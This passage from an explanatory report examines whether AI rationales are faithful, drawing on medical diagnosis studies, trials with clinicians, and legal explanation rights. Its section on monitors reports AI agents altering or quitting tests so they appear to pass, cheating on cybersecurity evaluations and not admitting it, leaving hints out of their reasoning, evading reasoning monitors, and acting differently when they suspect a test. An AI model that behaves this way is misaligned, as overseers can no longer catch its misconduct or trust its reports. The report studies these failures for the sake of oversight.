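A clinician can often check a model's diagnosis herself, but she needs the rationale to help her notice when a correct diagnosis rests on grounds that will fail for the next patient. Suppose the ward code in the earlier example belongs to the cardiology ward. The model will correctly flag a sick man there but miss a man with the same disease on a surgical ward, and a rationale that cites chest pain will hide the model's reliance on the ward code.

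Researchers have mostly tested medical rationales on exam questions, which have known answers and are easy to edit.

### Changing the patient's details

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests. They gave 14 language models questions from four medical datasets and made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the chain-of-thought and 13 to the question. Some edits changed the patient's age or sex, negated a symptom, or reversed its severity, such as from "mild" to "severe". The models generated about 364,000 answers in all.

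On a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different condition that develops over years of living at high altitude. The model still discussed acute mountain sickness in its reasoning and chose acetazolamide again.

Xu and colleagues call this decoupling. Their Chain-Decoupling Rate is the share of edits after which the reasoning doesn't mention the new fact and the answer stays the same. They calculated it for edits to age, sex, negation and severity, using 10,615 edited questions and the 11 models whose reasoning they had stored:

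| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The rate is therefore 72.9%. That figure comes from a crude method, a program that searched the reasoning for the new words, but using a language model to judge the meaning instead gave a similar rate of 74.3%.

### What an unchanged answer means

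Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought a different answer had become correct. Keeping the original answer was therefore usually reasonable. Even in the mountain sickness question, acetazolamide is arguably still the best of the four options.

This rules out the most alarming interpretation of the 72.9%, that the models got questions wrong because they ignored the patient's details. It also weakens the case that their reasoning was unfaithful. If a patient's age makes no difference to the answer, a good rationale may leave it out, yet the Chain-Decoupling Rate counts the omission as a failure. Judging by how often each type of edit was possible, more than half of the edits probably changed age or sex. In the mountain sickness case, the reasoning misstates the question, which is worse than an omission, but the rate counts reasoning that repeats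 the old fact together with reasoning that mentions neither version.

The 98.5% figure is less reliable than it seems. About a quarter of the sample had only an irrelevant sentence added, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, which nobody would expect to change the answer. The figure also includes questions that clinicians found ambiguous. The stricter of the two clinicians found 38% of the sample ambiguous and judged 27% of the edited questions invalid.

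The cases where the answer changed are more informative, because they work like a hint test. Edits changed 19.5% of answers, and the reasoning mentioned the new fact in 15% of those cases (2.9/19.5). But some of these models are unstable. In all nine models for which Xu and colleagues give a breakdown, adding an irrelevant sentence changed answers more often than changing the patient's age or sex did. Two models, Meditron 7B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, account for nearly half of the unmentioned changes.

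Xu and colleagues support their conclusion with two further tests. In one, they damaged the reasoning and had the model continue from it. Accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. But accuracy can stay steady while many answers change, as it did on the logic questions described earlier. Mistral 7B changed 22% of its answers when a step was missing, although its accuracy over all these edits rose slightly. Since inserting a pointless sentence changed 15% of its answers, losing the step may itself account for about 7 percentage points.

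The other test compared answers with and without written reasoning. Across nine models, the reasoning lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. The models could evidently answer most of the questions without it, and the school science experiments described earlier suggest that written reasoning matters least on such questions.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer, and they point out that this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful.

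### Removing the findings that a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the cited findings directly. Six models answered 150 questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for an answer is

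score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

On average, 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them.

Their own worked example raises doubts about the method. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother took lithium while pregnant. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts:

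- abnormal physical features
- heart defects
- the mother's substance use
- DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder
- hypoparathyroidism, the hormone deficiency itself

Bolla and colleagues report that removing the heart defects, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, which gives a score of 0.60. But the case printed in the paper mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism, both of which the model inferred. The closest text is the answer option "Low PTH", and deleting that would remove the answer the model had chosen. If there was nothing to remove, the answer must have changed for some other reason. In other cases, a concept absent from the question could just as easily score zero, because removing it leaves the question unchanged.

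Chance is another problem. Bolla and colleagues had also asked each model every unedited question ten times. The table compares how often a repeated run departed from the usual answer with how often the answer changed after a removal:

| Model | Different answer to the same question | Different answer after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8% | 33% |
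| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 27% | 28% |

If the runs with removals were equally random, chance would explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but little of MedGemma's. The average in the first column is 12%, about half the reported 23.3%. The paper describes no control for this randomness, such as removing an irrelevant phrase of the same length.

Chance could also produce part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers. When a model's answer varies between two diagnoses, it is more likely to be wrong and more likely to change whatever the researchers remove. Chance could likewise explain part of the paper's finding that answers models repeated more consistently had lower scores (a correlation of −0.47).

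Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting a diagnosis just because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. But when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists of concepts overlapped by only 3 to 13%. The low overlap between models may therefore reflect variation in how each model picks and words its reasons, so it is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently.

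### When either of two findings is enough

Redundancy also undermines tests that remove one finding at a time, as it does tests that delete reasoning steps. Imagine a model that diagnoses a heart attack if a patient has either a raised ST segment on the electrocardiogram or a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. One patient has both, and the model cites both:

| Findings left in the record | Model's diagnosis |
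|---|---|
| Raised ST segment and high troponin | Heart attack |
| High troponin only | Heart attack |
| Raised ST segment only | Heart attack |
| Neither | No heart attack |

Removing either finding alone doesn't change the diagnosis, so the model scores 0 out of 2 even though its rationale is accurate. A model that diagnosed the patient from his ward code but cited the same two findings would also score 0. The two models differ in the last row, because the ward-code model would still diagnose a heart attack with both findings removed. Replacing a finding instead of deleting it, as Matton and colleagues do, has the same problem.

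The problem gets worse as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose each finding is worth one point and the model makes the diagnosis at three points. If a patient has exactly three findings, removing any one changes the diagnosis and the score is 1, but if a patient has five, no single removal changes it and the score is 0. The clearest cases therefore get the lowest scores. A model is also most likely to get these cases right, so correct answers would score lower than incorrect ones even without any rationalisation. This also fits Bolla and colleagues' finding that scores rose with question difficulty.

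Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a finding may leave redundant clues. A better test would remove the cited findings in combination. Five findings give only 32 combinations (2⁵), which is practical for a few hundred questions. For comparison, the experimenter could remove the same number of uncited findings. If removing the cited ones changed the answer much more often, the rationale would have identified findings that mattered to the answer.

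### Larger commercial models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They describe this as removing reasoning steps, but the text they removed came from the question. Only 10 to 12% of these removals changed the answer.

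In their printed example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The first removal blacks out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence repeats that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so the model can still read the fact that the test was supposed to remove.

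For all three models, removing a step turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, and accuracy fell by 2 to 8 points. Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals helped more often than they did harm, which would be strange if the steps mattered, but they reach this conclusion by comparing percentages of groups of very different sizes. For GPT-5, the average removal spoiled 5% of 92 correct answers, or four to five, and corrected 31% of 8 wrong ones, or two to three.

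The team's hint test had more troubling results. When the prompt ended with a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85% of cases. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint about half the time, while GPT-5's and Gemini's never did, according to a keyword search that the researchers checked by hand. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, so they show what a user would have read, not what the models may have written in hidden reasoning. The result still matters to doctors, because a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could act as such a hint.

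In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed sentences from the reasoning itself for 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On 486 medical questions, removing any one step changed Claude's answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4. In their example from Claude, the last of eleven steps names the diagnosis and the answer letter, so the model can copy its answer from there whichever earlier step is missing.

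They also checked whether a single step was enough to recover the answer. This is a useful addition, since it can reveal that several steps each suffice. But their overall score counts such sufficiency against a model:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In the heart attack model, either of two findings is enough on its own, so the necessity would be 0 and the sufficiency 1. The model's score would be 0, and its rationale would be classed as decorative even though it is accurate.

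Some of the results also need checking. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 42% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 89% in Afolabi and colleagues' sample. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low score to wrong conclusions by the model, but a fault in how they collected or read its answers seems more likely.

### Reasons that cite an image

Models that interpret scans can give reasons that refer to something in the image. Johannes Moll and colleagues tested such reasons on chest X-rays by adding a false opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, then checking whether the chain-of-thought mentioned it. According to Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, text cues affected the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its explanations.

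Bhowal and Mahanta edited the reasoning instead. They took two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B, and changed one clinical detail in what each had written about a scan, such as whether a mass was present. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one that the edited text implied. The models received the text either as their own reasoning or under the label "Evidence":

| Model | Followed the edit when labelled as evidence | Followed the edit as its own reasoning |
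|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 55.9% | 61.6% |

Paraphrases that kept the meaning changed at most about 3% of answers. This is the best evidence in medicine that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer. It also shows how much the result depends on the way the experimenter presents the edited text. On the label alone, LLaVA-Med would have seemed to ignore its reasoning most of the time.

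However, the reasoning may influence the final answer simply by stating it first. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, and one example reads "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already answers it.

The models were much worse at following edits that swapped left and right than edits about whether a finding was present. LLaVA-Med followed 17% of the left-right edits, compared with 86% of the presence edits, and MedGemma followed 47%, compared with 74%. There were only 29 and 38 left-right cases, but the weakness matters because an error about the side can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

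Even if a model's answer follows from its reasoning, it tells a doctor little if that reasoning isn't based on the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On six sets of questions, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Some of this accuracy came from lucky guesses, and many questions contain clues to their answers. But the models also described details of the missing images, in text that looked the same as their reasoning about real ones. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to interpret scans and skin photographs that did not exist, its diagnoses often included heart attacks and melanoma.

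Models differ in how much their answers depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that, without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers. LLaVA-Med kept all of its correct answers when the X-ray was replaced by random noise or a photograph of a cat. Together with Bhowal and Mahanta's results, this suggests that LLaVA-Med's answers usually follow from its written reasons, but that those reasons may depend little on the scan.

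A model's rationale can mention that an image is missing even when the model goes on to answer the question. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) describes a model that received 60 Italian medical exam questions with the real images replaced by blank ones. Its output mentioned the blank image in 35 cases, but it declined to answer in only four to six.

### From exam questions to patients

Many of these results come from small or older models. The 72.9% figure comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the newest models Bolla and colleagues tested were inexpensive or free to download. Afolabi and colleagues, Basu and Chakraborty, and Asadi and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but the companies have since replaced them all with newer generations.

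The lack of tests on real patient records is a bigger gap. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed ways of assessing clinical reasoning and found one medical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed cited evidence to see whether the answer changed. They found none that did this with free-text answers about a patient's full record. An exam question is a paragraph in which nearly every detail has a purpose, whereas a record may hold years of notes that repeat or correct one another. The same finding can appear in a dozen places, so deleting one mention would prove even less than it does in an exam question. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's exam results only weakly predicted its performance on real cases.

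Researchers do use real patient data to study rationales in other ways. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists and trainees as they reasoned aloud about 50,312 chest X-rays. Researchers can use the recordings to check whether a model reasons as experts do, which is a test of plausibility. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that writes a prognosis from a patient's record and links each of five factors to supporting evidence. In one check, GPT-4o judges, without seeing the record, whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence. A rationale could pass this check even if the system had based its prediction on something else.

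Until someone runs such tests on real records, a clinician should treat each finding that a rationale cites as a hypothesis and check it against the chart. She can confirm that the finding is there, concerns the correct side of the body, and supports the diagnosis. These checks will catch invented findings and bad arguments, but they won't expose the model that relied on a ward code, because the chest pain it cited will be in the chart. To find that fault, the hospital would have to run the model on altered records, removing the cited findings together and changing details that the rationale never mentions.

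## How people, monitors and courts use the explanations

A doctor reads a rationale to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. A monitoring program checks an AI agent's reasoning for signs of misconduct, and a court considers whether a rejected applicant received the reasons he was legally entitled to. An explanation can be useful for one of these purposes and of little use for another.

### People deciding whether to accept advice

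Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), tested whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. More than 1,500 crowd workers judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from the American law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or written reasons. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

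Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If rejecting wrong advice always leads them to the right answer, they are right 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, their accuracy rises to 82%, but they catch only 50% of the system's errors instead of 60%.

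Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people often ignore explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) reports their five studies, in which a total of 731 participants had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw a route to it. Seeing the route reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) in hard mazes but not in easy ones. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

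A simple calculation shows why the difficulty of the task matters. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the cost of accepting wrong advice, R the cost of redoing the task and V the cost of checking the explanation. If a check catches every error, and the person then redoes the task correctly, the expected costs are

accept: pL

redo: R

check: V + pR

Checking is cheaper than redoing the task when V is less than (1 − p)R. With p = 0.2, L = 100 minutes and R = 10 minutes, the costs are:

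| What the person does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | 20 minutes |
| Redoes the task | 10 minutes |
| Checks an explanation that takes 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Checks an explanation that takes 9 minutes | 11 minutes |

If the task took only one minute, checking the explanation would have to take less than 48 seconds. Tracing the suggested route through an easy maze takes about as long as finding a route without help.

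A maze also suits this kind of explanation because any route to the wrong exit must cross a wall. People can check the route whether or not the AI used it to choose the exit, so the explanation can be useful without being faithful. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because few explanations allow this kind of check.

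Medical rationales are harder to verify. A doctor can quickly confirm that a patient has chest pain, but this doesn't establish heart disease, because patients without it can have chest pain too. If a two-minute check caught only half of the errors, the expected total in the example would rise from 4 minutes to 13 (2 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 100), which is more than redoing the task would take.

### Trials with clinicians

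In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw which regions of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

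Their accuracy without AI was 73%. With AI, it changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to biased advice, but the 95% confidence interval for this benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Some highlighted regions had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have alerted clinicians to the bias, but an explanation that correctly points to a fault helps only if the reader recognises the fault.

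The form of the explanation also matters. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Drew Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians diagnose chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. Marking the area made good advice more persuasive. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were right about 93% of the time, compared with about 85% for those who saw similar images. But marking the area didn't help physicians recognise bad advice, and both groups were right only about a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong.

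Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians with such training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The trial measured the effect of wrong advice as a whole, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the accompanying reasons.

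In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of a model's reasons on how much people rely on its answers. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources and notice contradictions without having to answer the question themselves. These participants weren't professionals, but a hospital could apply the same idea by linking each finding in a rationale to its place in the patient's record.

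### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

An AI agent can carry out hundreds of steps, such as writing and running code, faster than a person can review them. Developers therefore use other language models as monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that these monitors read the agent's actions, its chain-of-thought or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

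A chain-of-thought can fail the requirements for a faithful explanation and still be useful to a monitor. For example, an agent told to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might change the tests instead. If it writes "I'll change the test so that it always passes," the monitor can raise an alarm from that sentence alone, even if the text leaves out everything else that led to the decision. The monitor needs only enough evidence to stop the agent or call a person.

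The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks, and its reasoning triggers the monitor's alarm in 60% of those tasks and 1% of the others, an alarm would raise the chance of misconduct from 1% to 38% (0.006/0.0159). No alarm would lower it only to 0.4%. Over 10,000 tasks, the monitor would catch 60 cases of misconduct and miss 40.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI studied agents that made tests appear to pass by quitting them early. A monitor that saw only the agents' actions caught about 60% of these cases, while one that also read their reasoning caught 95%, according to a Japanese explainer, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026). The researchers advised developers not to penalise such reasoning strongly in training, so that it stays visible.

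Agents don't always write about their misconduct, though. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which a monitor could have noticed. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, because they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers trained the models.

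Telling models that their reasoning is being monitored doesn't seem to help either. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of cases normally and in 21.8% when told they were being monitored, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When asked directly, they confirmed having seen the hint in 99.4% of cases. This doesn't establish that they deliberately left it out, as the paper infers, because a model can register a hint without being influenced by it, and its confirmation is itself only a self-report.

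Young suggests that monitors flag any difference between what a model mentions in its reasoning and what it mentions in its answer. In his hint tests, this rule would have flagged just over half of the answers influenced by the hints. It would produce many false alarms, since answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, and it would miss cases where neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

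### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

A 2026 test by Britain's AISI gave the opposite result to OpenAI's. GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor, reviewing records of a security simulation in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed violations. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain-of-thought.

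| Test | Missed with actions only | Missed with actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 40% | 5% |
| AISI, 2026 | 19% | 51% |

Exame adds that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. If the monitor reviewed the same records both times, there must have been at least 37, the smallest number that allows both 19% (7 of 37) and 51% (19 of 37). Even with only 37 records, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.03 on the least favorable assumption about which violations the monitor missed each time). The evidence would be weaker if the records came from very similar runs.

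The reported figures also leave out false alarms. A monitor that flags runs less readily will miss more violations but also raise fewer false alarms, so the result alone doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra became worse at distinguishing runs with violations from runs without them.

The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible justification for actions it would otherwise have flagged. People in Bansal and colleagues' experiment likewise accepted more wrong advice when it came with reasons. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

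AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the institute thinks made its tests less effective and harder to compare. The monitor and the agent were the same two models in both conditions, so a shared blind spot can explain the increase only if it made the monitor especially receptive to the agent's reasoning. Repeating the test with a monitor from another company would help settle whether it did.

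Despite this result, a developer could still use the reasoning by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the actions and reasoning together, and investigating if either review raises an alarm. On AISI's records, this would miss at most about 19% of the violations, because the actions-only review would catch the rest. It would require a second review and raise more false alarms. Exame also cites other 2026 experiments in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions did not show.

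Monitoring may become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of models before release, and Taylor and colleagues write that some of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

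The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. He accepts that monitors reading both actions and reasoning could still detect particular acts of sabotage, but expects such monitoring to become less useful.

A monitor's detection rate in tests may also not carry over to ordinary use if the model reasons or behaves differently when it suspects a test. In another OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57 to 84% of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24% of the real coding sessions examined.

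### What EU law requires companies to explain

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability. Most existing legal rights to an explanation address the narrower problem of a decision about one person.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. A recital in the law's introductory text mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals aren't binding.

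In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation a person can require for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer as insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that the person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

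The Court suggested that a company could meet the duty with a counterfactual, by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender might write, "With an annual income of €28,000 instead of €25,000, you would have passed." The suggestion is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory or specify which of several possible changes a company should report. The change also does not have to be one that the applicant can make.

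A company can't withhold all information just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose.

The duty depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. A doctor who considers a model's flag, examines the patient and makes her own diagnosis has not left the decision to a machine. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. That case concerned credit, but a hospital that followed a model's flags almost automatically might face a similar argument.

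France requires more of public bodies. Under a 2016 law, a citizen can ask how much an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision, what data it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted them. This right applies even if the algorithm only supported an official's decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision ask the organisation using the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a person takes part in the decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

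Diagnostic software and automated cars, the main examples in the earlier sections, don't fit this list well. The Act generally treats diagnostic software as high-risk through medical device rules, not through Annex III, and cars have their own approval rules. A patient who is misdiagnosed or a cyclist hit by an automated car may therefore have to rely on other law to get an explanation.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapters on high-risk systems. Article 86 is not in those chapters, but it depends on them to determine which systems are high-risk, so postponing them can limit the right's practical effect even if Article 86 keeps its own date.

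### Credit denials in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for credit denials long before language models existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific principal reasons, and telling an applicant only that he failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

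The commentary comes close to distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. The lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered and include every principal one. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

A lender can choose its reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. Here is an invented scoring system with a pass mark of 200:

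| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Age of car | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 150 | 205 | 55 |

The lender could accurately name existing debt and the age of the car as the main reasons. But if the applicant raised his points on both to the average, he would have 195 and still fail. A list of reasons is therefore not a counterfactual explanation. Regulation B does not require a counterfactual, or even a statement of how a factor counted against the applicant.

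### Whether the law requires a test of faithfulness

These rules require explanations to be true to the decision, but none specifies an experiment to prove that they are. The European judgment refers to the principles actually applied, and the American commentary refers to the factors actually considered. A lender that used a language model to write convincing reasons unconnected to its scoring model could break either rule. Article 86 is less specific, and a company might satisfy it by describing the system's role and the main elements of a decision without explaining what caused the system's output.

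The closest thing to a testing requirement is a 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency responsible for Regulation B. The bureau warned that lenders can't use a model's complexity to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It noted that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to validate those approximations. It did not specify how, and such guidance does not bind courts. The bureau also withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so the regulation and its commentary are a firmer basis for a claim.

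Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an automated decision usually want something done about it, not an explanation, and that audits may protect them better. Audits could also test whether explanations are faithful. A lender can rerun its model with the applicant's income changed to €28,000 and check whether the result changes. An auditor could test a list of reasons by changing the named factors together, as suggested earlier for medical findings. Both checks require the lender to keep the version of the model that made the decision and the data it used.
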